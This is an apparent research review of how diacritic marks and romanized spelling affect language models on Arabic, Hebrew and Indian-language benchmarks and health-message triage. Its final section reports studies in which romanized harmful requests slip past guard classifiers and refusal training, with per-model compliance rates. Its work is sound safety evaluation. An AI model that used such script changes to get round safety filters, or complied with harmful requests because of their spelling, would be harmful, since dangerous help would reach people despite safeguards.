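Deleting the original marks made almost no difference to accuracy. In 22 of the 27 comparisons of a model's scores on a benchmark with and without the marks, the change was small enough to be due to chance. In the other five, deletion lowered accuracy four times and raised it once. The effect was small partly because only about one question in six had any marks, and in ArabCulture and AraTrust they appeared on less than 2% of words.

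Inoue and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on questions that originally had at least one mark. Average accuracy was 67.4 with the marks and 67.0 without them. They conclude that keeping natural marks often helps, but the average gain was only 0.4 points, and GPT-4o and Qwen3 did slightly better without the marks.

Adding full diacritics lowered accuracy by more than chance would explain in 23 of the 27 comparisons. The two largest losses were both on AraTrust, where Jais fell from 79.5 to 56.5 and Llama 3.1 from 83.5 to 62.1. The average loss on ArabCulture was only 1.6 points, but six of the models scored 35% to 37% on the original questions, so their scores had little room to fall. GPT-4o lost 1.4 points on the school exams and 1.1 on ArabCulture, and gained 0.4 on AraTrust.

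### Wrong marks in the fully marked questions

The software that added the full marks gets 88.9% of words right, so roughly one word in nine has at least one wrong mark. If errors are independent, about 69% of ten-word questions would contain at least one (1 − 0.889¹⁰). For example, the software might mark the word for "writer" as "he corresponded", and a model that read the marks correctly would then misunderstand the question.

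The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of tashkīl and of mistakes in tashkīl, which Inoue and colleagues list among their limitations. GPT-4o lost little performance on the same text, which suggests that the mistakes seldom made a question unanswerable. But a strong model may be able to ignore a nonsensical mark that would mislead a weaker one.

Linguists could remove the problem by correcting the software's marks on a sample of questions. Researchers could then test each model on the questions without marks, with the corrected marks and with the software's marks. Comparing the first two versions would isolate the effect of correct tashkīl, and comparing the last two would isolate the effect of the software's errors. Researchers could also start with text that an editor has marked in full, such as a school reader, and compare each model's results with and without the marks.

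### Pointed and unpointed Hebrew

There is much less evidence on Hebrew. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested language models on the same Hebrew questions with and without niqqud, with nothing else changed.

The closest study is *When Similar Means Different* (Liang, Abo Mokh and Alhafni, 2026), which tested 16 models on 1,858 pairs of similar Arabic and Hebrew words. Some pairs share a root and a meaning, some are false friends, such as Arabic *kharīf* "autumn" and Hebrew *ḥóref* "winter", and the rest are loanwords like "sushi". In one task, the models had to classify each pair, first from the words alone and then with an example sentence for each word. In another, they were given an Arabic sentence and a Hebrew one and had to decide whether the first, the second or both made sense.

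The researchers ran the tasks on ordinary text and on text with tashkīl and niqqud. The accuracy percentages below combine the baseline scores with the changes that Liang and colleagues report.

| Model | Word pairs, unmarked → marked | Word pairs with sentences, unmarked → marked | Which sentence makes sense, unmarked → marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 81.9 → 80.1 | 92.0 → 90.0 | 79.0 → 33.1 |
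| Qwen3.6-Plus (April 2026) | 82.1 → 79.4 | 89.6 → 88.4 | 79.0 → 34.9 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 78.5 → 77.8 | 91.0 → 90.1 | 79.6 → 36.5 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 73.9 → 75.6 | 89.0 → 89.8 | 74.8 → 44.9 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 76.9 → 69.8 | 82.0 → 76.9 | 57.2 → 55.2 |

Marks probably did not remove GPT-5.4's ability to judge sentences, even though its score with marks looks like guessing, which would give about 33% with three choices. The middle column shows that GPT-5.4 gained almost as much from marked example sentences as from unmarked ones, and it reached 90%. It would not have benefited from the marked examples if it could not read them.

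Software errors are a better explanation. Liang and colleagues also added the marks automatically, using CAMeL Tools for Arabic and a speech-synthesis tool presented in *Phonikud* (2025) for Hebrew. Their Arabic sentences average about 14 words, so if the Arabic software was as accurate as the version in Inoue and colleagues' study, about four sentences in five contained a wrong mark. A reader can overlook such a mistake in most tasks, but this task was to judge whether a sentence was acceptable, and a wrong mark may stop a sentence from making sense.

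The pattern of mistakes fits this account. Both sentences were correct in two-thirds of the questions, and with marks the models tended to choose only the Hebrew one. Of the 364 cases in which only the Hebrew sentence was correct, Gemma 4 got 315 right with marks and 223 without. But it also switched to the Hebrew sentence in 204 cases where only the Arabic one was correct. The errors in the Arabic marks may have been easier to detect, or the models may have been less used to marked Arabic.

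Liang and colleagues changed the Hebrew and Arabic text together, so their results cannot separate the effect of Hebrew niqqud from that of Arabic tashkīl. Marking one language at a time, with human corrections, would separate the two effects. Their study includes models from early 2026, but no comparable results appear to exist for frontier models released later that year.

### Should developers delete the marks?

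Many developers of Arabic software remove tashkīl before a model sees the text. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. The marks are rare, so a model will seldom need them.
2. Writers use them inconsistently, so one word ends up with several spellings.
3. Readers can recover them from context, so deleting them loses little.

If all three hold, deletion gives every word a single familiar spelling at almost no cost.

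Gorman and Pinter accept that Arabic and Hebrew writers seldom use the marks, but they don't think this justifies deleting them. Teaching materials and religious texts include the marks, and a model cannot learn to handle marked text if developers remove all examples from its training data. Gorman and Pinter believe this deletion is a major reason language models are poor at adding marks.

They address inconsistency with Unicode normalization, which loses far less than deletion does. But it fixes only differences in encoding, such as the order of the marks on a doubled consonant. Elgamal and colleagues also found marks on the wrong letter, two incompatible vowels on one consonant, and several accepted ways of marking the same word. *Brīṭāniyā* "Britain", for instance, may or may not have a short vowel after the *b*. Even standards for "full" marking differ on whether the *n* of *min* "from"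 needs a sign to show that no vowel follows. Normalization removes none of these differences, so the second premise still partly holds.

Gorman and Pinter point out that programs that restore marks from context still get roughly one word in ten wrong in Hebrew, with similar rates in Arabic. Their sample of a Hebrew news story that ChatGPT pointed (added marks to) in February 2025 contains wrong points, missing points and changed letters. Shmidman, Shmidman and colleagues (2026), in *Dicta-LM 3.0*, tested the same skill on sentences that linguists had pointed by hand. Their 24-billion-parameter Hebrew model pointed 86.86% of words correctly, compared with 60.21% for Gemma 3 27B and 4.05% for Llama 3.3 70B.

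Those scores measure how well a model writes niqqud, which does not reliably indicate how well it understands Hebrew. Llama 3.3 beat the Hebrew model on a test of ambiguous pronouns, 83.45 to 78.06, and tied with it on Israeli trivia. A model can evidently understand an unpointed sentence without being able to add its vowels. The third premise is therefore stronger for question-answering systems than the pointing scores suggest, but it is weak for systems that have to read the text aloud.

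Two of Gorman and Pinter's other cases involve Hebrew. In the first, social scientists told them that Hebrew speech recognition produces unpointed transcripts, whose ambiguity causes mistakes in grammar-analysis programs. The recording contained the vowels, so the recognizer discarded information that the next program needed. Gorman and Pinter give no error rates. In the second, MarianNMT made a verb masculine despite its feminine subject when translating from Spanish to Hebrew, because *burlándose* "mocking" lacked its accent. The word was still unambiguous without the accent. Gorman and Pinter suspect that the unfamiliar spelling stopped the model from matching the verb to its subject.

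The best evidence for deleting the marks comes from search. *What the Query Remembers* (Zouak, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that find a classical Arabic poem from a description or a half-remembered line. Deleting the marks raised the share of searches with the right poem in the first five results by 27 to 47 percentage points for all three models on which it was tried. Poems often have marks that people don't type when they search, so deleting them makes the poem match the query. But merging similar letters as well, such as the forms of *alif* with and without a hamza, lowered the share by 1.9 to 8.9 points. *AraToken* (2025) nevertheless includes that merging in its recommended clean-up of Arabic text, and compares tokenizers with and without tashkīl.

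A system can use both the marked and unmarked versions of a text. *Grounding Arabic LLMs in the Doha Historical Dictionary* (2026) describes one that searches 198,346 dictionary entries with the marks removed, then passes the marked originals to the model that writes the answer. Removing the marks makes spellings match during the search, and the marks in the originals show the model which word an entry is about.

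Much of the disagreement depends on whether the model has already been trained. Gorman and Pinter want developers to keep marks in training data so that future models can use them. Inoue and colleagues tested finished models, and deleting the added marks brought their average accuracy back from 56.2 to 62.7. Both positions can be right, because a user of Llama 3.1 may do well to strip the marks from a fully marked question, while the developers of its successor should train on marked text.

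### Why correct marks can lower accuracy

A language model has learned from a limited set of examples, so its errors have two sources. If *X* is the text as the model receives it and *Y* is the correct answer, the model's average loss in bits is:

loss = H(Y | X) + D

H(Y | X) is the uncertainty an ideal reader would still have. *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from the model's probabilities differing from the ideal reader's. Correct marks never increase H(Y | X), but they can increase *D* if the model has seen few marked examples.

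In a hypothetical example, an unmarked question has 0.10 bits of uncertainty and 0.30 bits of extra loss, for a total loss of 0.40 bits. Adding marks halves the uncertainty to 0.05 but doubles the extra loss to 0.60, so the total rises to 0.65. Accuracy usually falls as the total loss rises. In most exam questions, context already makes nearly every word clear, so marks can remove little uncertainty.

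The loss of accuracy on marked text could come from splitting words into many tokens, from unfamiliarity with such text, or from both. Splitting explains only part of Inoue and colleagues' results. Across their nine models, the correlation between tokens per word in fully marked text and loss of accuracy is only about 0.18. Llama 3.1 and AceGPT-v2 have identical token counts, but Llama lost 12.4 points and AceGPT-v2 lost 7.5. Jais 2 splits marked words into more tokens than Jais does, but lost about half as much accuracy. In the *TokSuite* experiment, the model that processes text as single bytes lost as much accuracy on marked Farsi as the average model did.

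Inoue and colleagues also compared the models' internal vectors for marked and unmarked forms of the same words. The vectors differed most at the first layer and became nearly identical in the middle layers. This similarity does not establish that the models identified the two forms as the same word, because vectors for unrelated words also become more alike in those layers.

Familiarity with marked text is the more likely reason for the differences between models that share a tokenizer, but developers rarely publish how much marked text they trained on. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on the same Arabic text with different proportions of correct tashkīl, but no such experiment appears to have been published.

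## Romanized text: understanding it and following instructions

Writing a Hindi word in Latin letters replaces every letter, whereas removing the marks from an Arabic or Yorùbá word leaves most letters in place. How hard the romanized text is to read depends partly on the kind of romanization.

### Standard transliteration and everyday romanization

A standard transliteration system gives each letter of the original script its own Latin spelling, so a program can convert the text back without loss. ITRANS, a system for Indian scripts, writes the Hindi words *कम* "less" and *काम* "work" as *kama* and *kAma*, with a capital letter for the long vowel. Buckwalter, a system for Arabic, writes the letters *كتب* as *ktb*.

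Everyday romanization has no fixed spelling. Hindi speakers may write the Hindi words for "less" and "work" both as *kam*, or spell "work" as *kaam*. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a study of health queries, gives the example message *8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye*, which asks what to do and not do in the eighth month of pregnancy. The writer spells *kya* ("what") two ways, drops a vowel from *karna* ("do") and shortens *nahin* ("not") to *ni*.

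Arabizi is the everyday way of writing Arabic in Latin letters. Writers often use digits that resemble Arabic letters, such as 3 for *ع* and 7 for *ح*, so "my dear" may be *7abibi* or *habibi*. Moroccans, many of whom also write French, often use *ch* for a sound that Egyptians write as *sh*.

A program can only guess the original spelling of romanized text. In *Beyond Specialization*, Azam, Sadique and colleagues (2025) asked language models to convert single romanized words back to their original scripts. On one test set, GPT-4o got 62.5% of Bengali words exactly right, and IndicXlit, a program built for the task, got 55.3%. For Kannada, IndicXlit got 76.9% right and Gemma 3 27B got 48.5%. The words were given without context, so a program that converts whole sentences may do better.

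Romanization is very common in everyday writing in South Asia. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) cites a 2014 study of social media posts that mixed Hindi and English. In that study, native Hindi speakers wrote 93% of their posts in Latin letters and 3% in Devanagari, the usual script of Hindi.

Romanization can also reduce the number of tokens. Husain, Dabre and colleagues (2024) found in *ROMANSETU* that the tokenizer of Llama 2 (2023) used 7.36 tokens per Hindi word in Devanagari, 3.98 in a version of ITRANS and 2.98 in everyday romanization.

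### Romanized forms inside models

A language model revises its vectors layer by layer, then turns the final layer's output into a prediction of the next token. The logit lens applies that last step to earlier layers to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. *RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) used this method on models from 2023 and 2024. When Llama 2 translated the French *porte* "door" into Hindi, it wrote the answer in Devanagari, but pieces of the romanized form *darwaza* appeared in the predictions from layers 20 to 29.

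The researchers found such forms in Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian, but not in Chinese. They counted a romanized piece only if the model gave it a probability above 10%. In most of the languages, romanized pieces in Gemma 2 9B met this condition at most about 1% of the time for the first token of a word and up to about 20% for the last token, so the lens usually showed no romanized form.

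Saji and colleagues also tested whether the model represents a word's meaning the same way in both scripts. While Gemma 2 translated a Malayalam word into Italian, they replaced the word's vectors with those of a Hindi word with a different meaning. Replacing vectors from the early and middle layers could make the model give the Hindi word's meaning in Italian. The results were almost the same when the Hindi word was in Latin letters, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence below 0.01.

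Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, found much more separation. They looked for neurons, the small computing units in each layer, that respond mainly to one language. The sets of neurons for native-script text and its romanized version typically had a Jaccard similarity below 0.3, and the romanized set shared almost no neurons with the English set. Even deleting the diacritics from romanized Hindi changed most of the set. The separation persisted in models of 8 and 9 billion parameters that could translate romanized text fairly well, so poor handling of romanized text doesn't explain it.

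These findings are compatible because a vector can represent both what a sentence means and which script it is in. Verma and colleagues selected neurons that distinguish languages, so the low overlap does not describe the rest of the network. Some of these neurons affect which language the model writes. When the researchers replaced the activity of neurons specific to native-script Hindi with values typical of English, a small Llama model started writing English.

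Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, found both effects in the same models. Llama 3.1 and Aya Expanse passed through romanized forms when converting words between scripts, and their vectors for native and romanized sentences became easier to tell apart in later layers. The researchers averaged the vectors for 900 sentences in each script and calculated the direction from one average to the other:

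*v* = (romanized average − native average) / length of the difference

new vector = old vector + *α* × *v*

Adding this direction at every layer, with a strength *α* of about 0.25, usually made Llama 3.1 8B answer a Devanagari question in Latin letters while largely keeping the meaning. This suggests that the model represents script and meaning at least partly separately.

It is less certain that models need the romanized forms. Gurgurov and colleagues point out that the logit lens shows that a form is readable at some layer, not that the model uses it to produce the answer. They have better evidence that Latin script is the default for output. Switching off ten attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) made Llama 3.1 8B answer 20% of Devanagari prompts in Latin letters, but never made it answer a romanized prompt in Devanagari.

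### Sorting messages to a maternal health service

A model that represents the meaning of a romanized message may still handle it differently from the same message in Devanagari. Khullar and colleagues tested this with messages that pregnant women, mothers and carers sent over WhatsApp to a maternal health organization in India. They sampled 3,153 messages from about 133,000 conversations. The sample contained 1,774 romanized messages, 1,058 in native scripts and 321 in English. Writers used Latin letters in 702 of the 860 Hindi messages and 383 of the 523 messages in Telugu, a southern Indian language. Kannada, Marathi and Nepali writers used their native scripts more often.

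The task was triage, or sorting patients by urgency. Human annotators labelled each message "emergency", "non-emergency" or "insufficient information". As a check, annotators labelled 200 messages independently and agreed on 87.5% of them.

Each model received the same instructions, which included a list of emergency symptoms and ten rules. Bleeding, dizziness or pain in a particular place always counted as an emergency. If both "emergency" and "insufficient information" seemed plausible, the model had to choose "emergency". It could choose "insufficient information" only if the message was too vague to match any symptom. The instructions also stated that messages might be romanized and informal, and that models should not penalize them for it.

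The larger models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Next-80B, released in 2024 and 2025. The researchers also tested a Mixtral model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and Sarvam-M, a model for Indian languages.

The main measure was weighted F1. For each label, *P* is the share of the model's uses of the label that were correct, and *R* is the share of messages deserving the label that got it:

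F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for each label in proportion to how common the label is. Every model scored lower on romanized messages than on native-script ones. The five larger models each lost an average of between 1 and 8 points, and Sarvam-M lost nearly 7. The largest loss for a single language was 24 points, in Nepali. On Kannada, Qwen3-Next-80B fell from 81.8 to 59.5, while GPT-4o fell only from 77.8 to 75.0.

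These comparisons use different messages for romanized text and native scripts. Hindi made up 40% of the romanized messages but 15% of those in native scripts, and people who type in Latin letters may also ask different questions or write more carelessly. Khullar and colleagues therefore ran a parallel test with 453 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that physicians had sorted by urgency. They used GPT-4o to translate each prompt into the six languages, in both native script and Latin letters.

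On this test, the five larger models lost an average of 5.4 points when the text was romanized, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 3 points. This is the study's best evidence that romanization itself causes errors, because both versions had the same medical content. However, GPT-4o may have translated one version better than the other, and its romanized text is probably tidier than what people type on a phone.

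### Which mistakes became more common

The table shows how four of the larger models labelled the WhatsApp messages, on average.

| Correct label | Model's label | Native script | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Emergency | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergency | Non-emergency | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Emergency | Insufficient information | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Non-emergency | Non-emergency | 83.4% | 67.4% |
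| Non-emergency | Emergency | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Non-emergency | Insufficient information | 12.8% | 25.2% |

Romanization hardly changed the share of emergencies the models caught, and GPT-4o caught slightly more when the text was romanized. The models missed about a third in either script and 32% in English, so spelling did not cause most of the misses.

Romanized text did change how the models missed emergencies. They were less likely to call an emergency harmless and more likely to say that they lacked information. This mistake is less dangerous if the service responds with a follow-up question, but the patient is no better off if it does nothing.

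Most of the additional errors were in non-emergencies, where use of the label "insufficient information" nearly doubled. GPT-4o gave this label to the message about the eighth month, although it had evidently understood the question. Its explanation described the message as a "general inquiry", which should have made it a non-emergency.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes seems not to have understood the romanized text at all. The phrase "without translation" appeared 17 times in its explanations for wrong labels on romanized messages and never in its explanations for correct labels.

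### The repeated-run test

Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness a model uses when choosing tokens. At 0 it always picks the most probable one. Khullar and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on the same messages at five temperatures from 0 to 1 and counted how often the label changed:

flip rate = messages that received more than one label / all messages

For the WhatsApp messages, they left out the "insufficient information" category. In both datasets, romanized messages had a higher flip rate than native-script ones.

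This shows that the model's choice between labels was less secure for romanized text. Khullar and colleagues take it as a sign that small differences in spelling can change the outcome, but the test can't show that because the spelling stayed the same in every run. The four best models were also less likely to all agree on romanized messages (56.8%) than on native-script messages (66.5%) or English ones (68.2%).

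Researchers could test the effect of spelling by writing each message with several common romanizations, such as *karna* and *krna*, and running the model at temperature 0.

### Misunderstood messages and misapplied rules

A model can give a wrong label because it misread the message, or because it read the message correctly but applied the rules badly. To distinguish these errors, Khullar and colleagues had Qwen3-32B write out its reasoning before choosing a label. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the reasoning captured the main meaning of the message, regardless of the label. GPT-5.1 agreed with human judges in 85.8% of a sample of cases.

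The middle columns below show the share of errors on romanized text that involved a misunderstanding. The last column shows how much lower or higher weighted F1 was for the romanized version of HealthBench prompts that the model had understood in both scripts.

| Language | Misunderstood, WhatsApp | Misunderstood, HealthBench | Score change when both versions were understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 27.4% | 8.2% | −2.0 |
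| Punjabi | 53.4% | 18.0% | +0.8 |
| Marathi | 61.3% | 33.5% | −8.9 |
| Nepali | 65.6% | 38.5% | −4.7 |
| Telugu | 73.9% | 69.1% | −1.0 |
| Kannada | 80.6% | 69.5% | −11.2 |

Of the messages that the model labelled wrongly, it usually understood those in Hindi but usually misunderstood those in Telugu and Kannada. But these shares include errors that the model would also have made in the native script, so the last column better isolates the effect of romanization.

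Across all six languages, the score was 74.8 in native script and 70.9 in Latin letters, even though the model had apparently understood both. The loss was largest in Kannada and Marathi. Telugu lost only one point, so misunderstanding probably explains most of its larger overall loss. Changes of one or two points could easily be chance, with only 174 pairs in Telugu and 364 in Hindi.

In one Hindi example, a person who had colon surgery three days earlier reports stomach pain and a fever. Qwen3-32B identified all of these details in both the native-script and romanized versions. It labeled the native-script version an emergency but the romanized version only a possible emergency, reasoning that the person had not said how severe the symptoms were.

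Some of the apparent rule errors may still be partial misunderstandings. GPT-5.1 accepted reasoning that missed secondary details, and a detail such as how bad the pain is can determine the label. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

### Converting the text before triage

If romanization causes errors, converting the messages back to native script should prevent some of those errors. Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o do this and also translate the romanized messages into English. They then ran triage with GPT-4o and Qwen3-Next-80B.

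| Messages | GPT-4o, weighted F1 | Qwen3-Next-80B, weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Native script | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Romanized | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| Romanized, converted to native script | 80.1 | 78.0 |
| Romanized, translated into English | 78.9 | 77.1 |

Converting the romanized messages to native script raised GPT-4o's score by 4.2 points and Qwen's by 7.5, so that both matched or nearly matched their scores on native-script messages. GPT-4o wrote the conversions itself, so it could already extract the necessary information from the romanized text, but it used that information better after rewriting the text.

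The gain may not come from the change of script alone. Someone who converts *krna* to *करना* also corrects its spelling, and GPT-4o presumably did the same. Researchers could separate the two effects by correcting the spelling but keeping the Latin letters.

The researchers then tried a longer procedure in which the model converts a message to native script, cleans it up and reasons step by step before choosing a label. They applied it either to every message or only to those the model had first labelled "insufficient information". They call the second uncertainty-based selective routing. The results below are for romanized messages.

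| Method | GPT-4o, weighted F1 | GPT-4o, emergencies caught | Qwen3-Next-80B, weighted F1 | Qwen3-Next-80B, emergencies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 75.9 | 64.3% | 70.5 | 63.9% |
| Longer procedure for every message | 77.7 | 51.7% | 77.1 | 65.3% |
| Longer procedure only for "insufficient information" | 82.5 | 69.3% | 76.4 | 71.5% |

Applying the longer procedure to every message improved GPT-4o's overall score but made it miss many more emergencies. The experiment doesn't show whether the conversion or the step-by-step reasoning was responsible.

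Selective routing avoids this loss because it keeps every "emergency" label from the first round, so the second round can only add to the emergencies caught. It also re-examines messages labeled as lacking information. The models greatly overuse this label, since only 2.4% of the WhatsApp messages truly lacked information. Re-examining it helps in any script, and GPT-4o's score on native-script messages rose from 78.5 to 81.3. The gain on romanized messages therefore doesn't come purely from fixing the script problem.

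Selective routing cannot help when a model mislabels an emergency as a non-emergency in the first round, because that label is final. With romanized text, this happened to about 15% of emergencies.

The second round was needed for 24% of messages with GPT-4o and 16% with Qwen. Based on the study's token counts, routing reduced the amount of generated text by about 24% for GPT-4o and 52% for Qwen, compared with using the longer procedure on every message. The paper's text gives reductions of 76% and 85%, but these appear to be the shares of messages that skipped the second round.

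### The estimate of two million errors

Khullar and colleagues warn that romanization could cause nearly two million additional triage errors at the organization that supplied the messages. The calculation is:

41 million people × 56% romanized × 8.6% additional errors ≈ 2 million

This estimate is an extrapolation, and nobody observed these errors. It assumes that each of the 41 million people the organization has reached through all its programmes since 2014 sends one WhatsApp message, and that a language model sorts it. In fact, not all of them sent a message. The study used only past messages and did not deploy any model.

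The 56% comes from a sample balanced across languages, so the share among all users could differ. The 8.6% is more plausible. The study's counts of right and wrong answers imply that the error rate for romanized messages was about 8.0 percentage points higher with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 6.7 points higher with GPT-4o. But those counts also compare different messages from different people, and the controlled HealthBench test found a smaller loss.

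### Understanding a request and replying in the right form

Triage tests whether a model can follow rules about a romanized message, but it doesn't require the model to write romanized text. Chatbot users often expect an answer in the language and script they used. For example, a user who asks for the capital of India in romanized Hindi might want the answer in romanized Hindi too.

| Reply | Correct answer? | Correct form? |
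|---|---|---|
| *Bharat ki rajdhani Nayi Dilli hai.* | Yes | Yes |
| *भारत की राजधानी नई दिल्ली है।* | Yes | No, wrong script |
| *The capital of India is New Delhi.* | Yes | No, wrong language |
| *Bharat ki rajdhani Mumbai hai.* | No | Yes |

A single score for the whole reply doesn't show whether a model misunderstood the question or ignored the requested form. *Beyond 'One Language, One Script'* (2026), which tests models that process both images and text, tells them to copy one of the answer options exactly, in the script of the question. A program that accepts only exact matches would mark a correct answer in the wrong script as wrong. Checking only the script is also not enough, because romanized Hindi and English both use Latin letters.

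Das, Parmar and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy and form separately in *Indi-RomCoM*. They took 700 English examples from seven tasks, including arithmetic, sentiment and toxicity detection, and replaced some of the words with romanized Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil, at three levels of mixing. They instructed the models to respond in the same language and script as the input.

| Model | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, light mixing | Accuracy, heavy mixing | Replies counted as English |
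|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 68.7% | 63.4% | 61.2% | 35.9% |
| Sarvam-30B | 64.2% | 59.8% | 56.1% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026) | 61.4% | 56.2% | 54.1% | 44.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 50.1% | 48.6% | 47.9% | 99.7% |
| Mistral-3B | 37.2% | 24.8% | 19.7% | 86.3% |

Accuracy fell for most of the 19 models. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 5.3 points with light mixing and only 2.2 more with heavy mixing. The comparison is with English, so the losses combine the effects of another language, mixed sentences and Latin spelling. Isolating the effect of romanization would require a version in native script. Three open models have identical results in every column of the paper, which suggests a copying error.

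The measure in the last column is unreliable, so it is not clear evidence of understanding without compliance, even for Llama 3.1 8B, which lost little accuracy but apparently almost always replied in English. Two models that Das and colleagues trained on the mixed text gave exactly the expected answer about 86% of the time, yet the measure counted 99.9% of their replies as English. Das and colleagues attribute this to the Latin letters in those replies, so the measure probably counts a lot of romanized text as English. Some tasks also require only a number, such as 1 or 0, which has no language.

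Showing the models three worked examples raised their accuracy by 7 to 8%, but the gap between English and mixed text stayed about the same. Das and colleagues conclude that examples help models adopt the right form without improving their understanding of the mixed text. The results fit this conclusion, but part of the evidence is a drop in the same unreliable measure.

### Writing in romanized Hindi, Telugu and Kannada

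A test with English input can isolate a model's ability to produce the requested form, since current models rarely misunderstand English. In *The Invisible Gap*, Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026) gave four models 142 English questions with their answers and asked for romanized versions in three languages. The instructions prohibited native script but allowed some English words where they sounded natural.

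The table shows how many of the 142 answers in each language contained native script or other non-Latin characters, and how many were exact copies of the English.

| Model | Non-Latin characters: Hindi, Telugu, Kannada | English copies: Hindi, Telugu, Kannada |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0, 3, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 8, 24, 19 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 16, 19 |

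GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 nearly always complied. Gemini 2.5 Flash had one of these problems in about 12% of all its answers and Qwen3.5-35B in about 9%, mostly in Telugu and Kannada. Gemini mostly failed by switching to the native script, sometimes for whole paragraphs, while Qwen mostly failed by returning the English text unchanged.

Gemini's failures were clearly failures to follow the instruction, because it translated the text but used a prohibited script. Qwen's are harder to interpret, because it may have ignored the instruction or may not handle romanized Kannada well enough to carry it out. In 13 other cases Qwen got stuck repeating a word or phrase, which suggests limited ability.

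Common automatic scores can hide these failures. Sharma and colleagues used a program that compares the meaning of the output with the English original. In the Telugu test, it gave a perfect score of 1.000 when Qwen copied the English, but only 0.67 when Qwen actually wrote romanized Telugu.

Complying with the script rule does not guarantee natural writing. Native speakers rated 72 of the answers on a 12-point scale. GPT-5.5 averaged 10.73 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 9.30, mainly because Claude's wording was less natural and its tone less suitable. The two models' automatic scores differed by only 0.004. The ratings are a weak basis for ranking the models because each language had only one rater and the researchers deliberately chose many problematic answers.

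### Tests that do not yet exist

Instruction-following benchmarks usually contain requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. *IndicIFEval* (2026) has 25 types of such requirements for 14 Indian languages, but leaves requirements about romanization to future work.

There is even less evidence on Arabizi. *Nile-Chat* (2025) presents models for Egyptian Arabic in both Arabic and Latin script. *Jais 3* (2026) tests Arabic models on transliterating Darija, the Arabic of Morocco, which is a different skill from following instructions written in Arabizi.

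There are also no paired tests of instruction-following with and without marks in Yorùbá, Vietnamese or Hebrew. The Vietnamese classifiers that changed many of their decisions without marks only had to choose a label, and tests of romanized Bangla concern harmful requests, which the next section covers. There also appear to be no results for the strongest models of late 2026 that use the same instructions in native and romanized script and score the content of the reply separately from its form.

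## Whether refusals and safety filters hold when the spelling changes

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for making a weapon. Many services also run a guard model, a classifier that labels each request safe or unsafe before the chat model answers it. A simple argument suggests that refusals should survive a change of spelling:

1. The model understands the request in the new spelling.
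2. Safety training tied refusal to the meaning of a request, not to its spelling.
3. Therefore the model will also refuse the request in the new spelling.

Both premises are open to doubt. In the triage study, models misunderstood many romanized messages and also misjudged some that they had apparently understood.

### Understanding a request without using its meaning

*Recoverable but Unused* (2026) tested the first premise on six models, using two tasks in which a refusal could not affect the score. In one task, the model had to rewrite a romanized request in its native script. Five of the six models scored above 97% on text in ITRANS, the reversible system for Indian scripts. In the other task, the model had to pick the meaning of a request from four options. The wrong options were other requests of similar length with many of the same words, so recognizing one or two words was not enough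 to find the right one.

In all ten conditions that allowed a valid comparison, the models could match a larger share of ITRANS and Arabizi requests to the right English meaning than they engaged with when they simply had to reply. The gap ranged from 15.0 to 53.5 percentage points.

"Understands" in the first premise can therefore mean either that a model can work out the meaning when a task requires it, or that it actually uses the meaning when it writes a reply. The argument works only if models understand in the second sense, and these models often understood only in the first. The 97% figure is also weak evidence about everyday romanization, which is harder to convert back.

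### The same Bangla requests in two scripts

In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing only the script alters safety decisions. Bangla, also called Bengali, has about 250 million speakers, many of whom type it in Latin letters. The researchers collected 10,245 prompts from six sources and used a translation model to romanize each one while keeping its words. They also made a third version that mixed in words from English, Hindi or Urdu.

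The test set had 2,049 prompts, each with one of four labels. "Safe" prompts contained no harmful request, and "offensive" ones were insulting or discriminatory but did not ask for harmful help. "Harmful" prompts asked for help with lower-risk harms, and "severe" prompts asked for help with higher-risk ones. Six models first labelled every prompt, then in a separate run answered the 1,351 that were not safe.

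A useful answer counted as an appropriate response to an offensive prompt. For harmful and severe prompts, an appropriate response was a refusal, a safe redirection or information limited to reducing harm. Two other language models judged the responses, and a third settled their disagreements.

| Model | Unsafe prompts labelled safe, Bangla → Latin script | Appropriate responses, Bangla → Latin script | Compliance with harmful and severe prompts, Bangla → Latin script |
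|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4% → 49.1% | 80.1% → 76.9% | 37.2% → 40.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2% → 60.7% | 79.2% → 69.8% | 37.3% → 41.1% |
| Command A+ | 49.2% → 87.8% | 78.5% → 59.1% | 32.0% → 17.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8% → 61.2% | 72.7% → 62.4% | 44.2% → 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8% → 54.4% | 87.3% → 80.1% | 24.3% → 29.6% |
| TigerLLM 9B | 47.6% → 67.4% | 72.2% → 59.9% | 39.8% → 21.9% |
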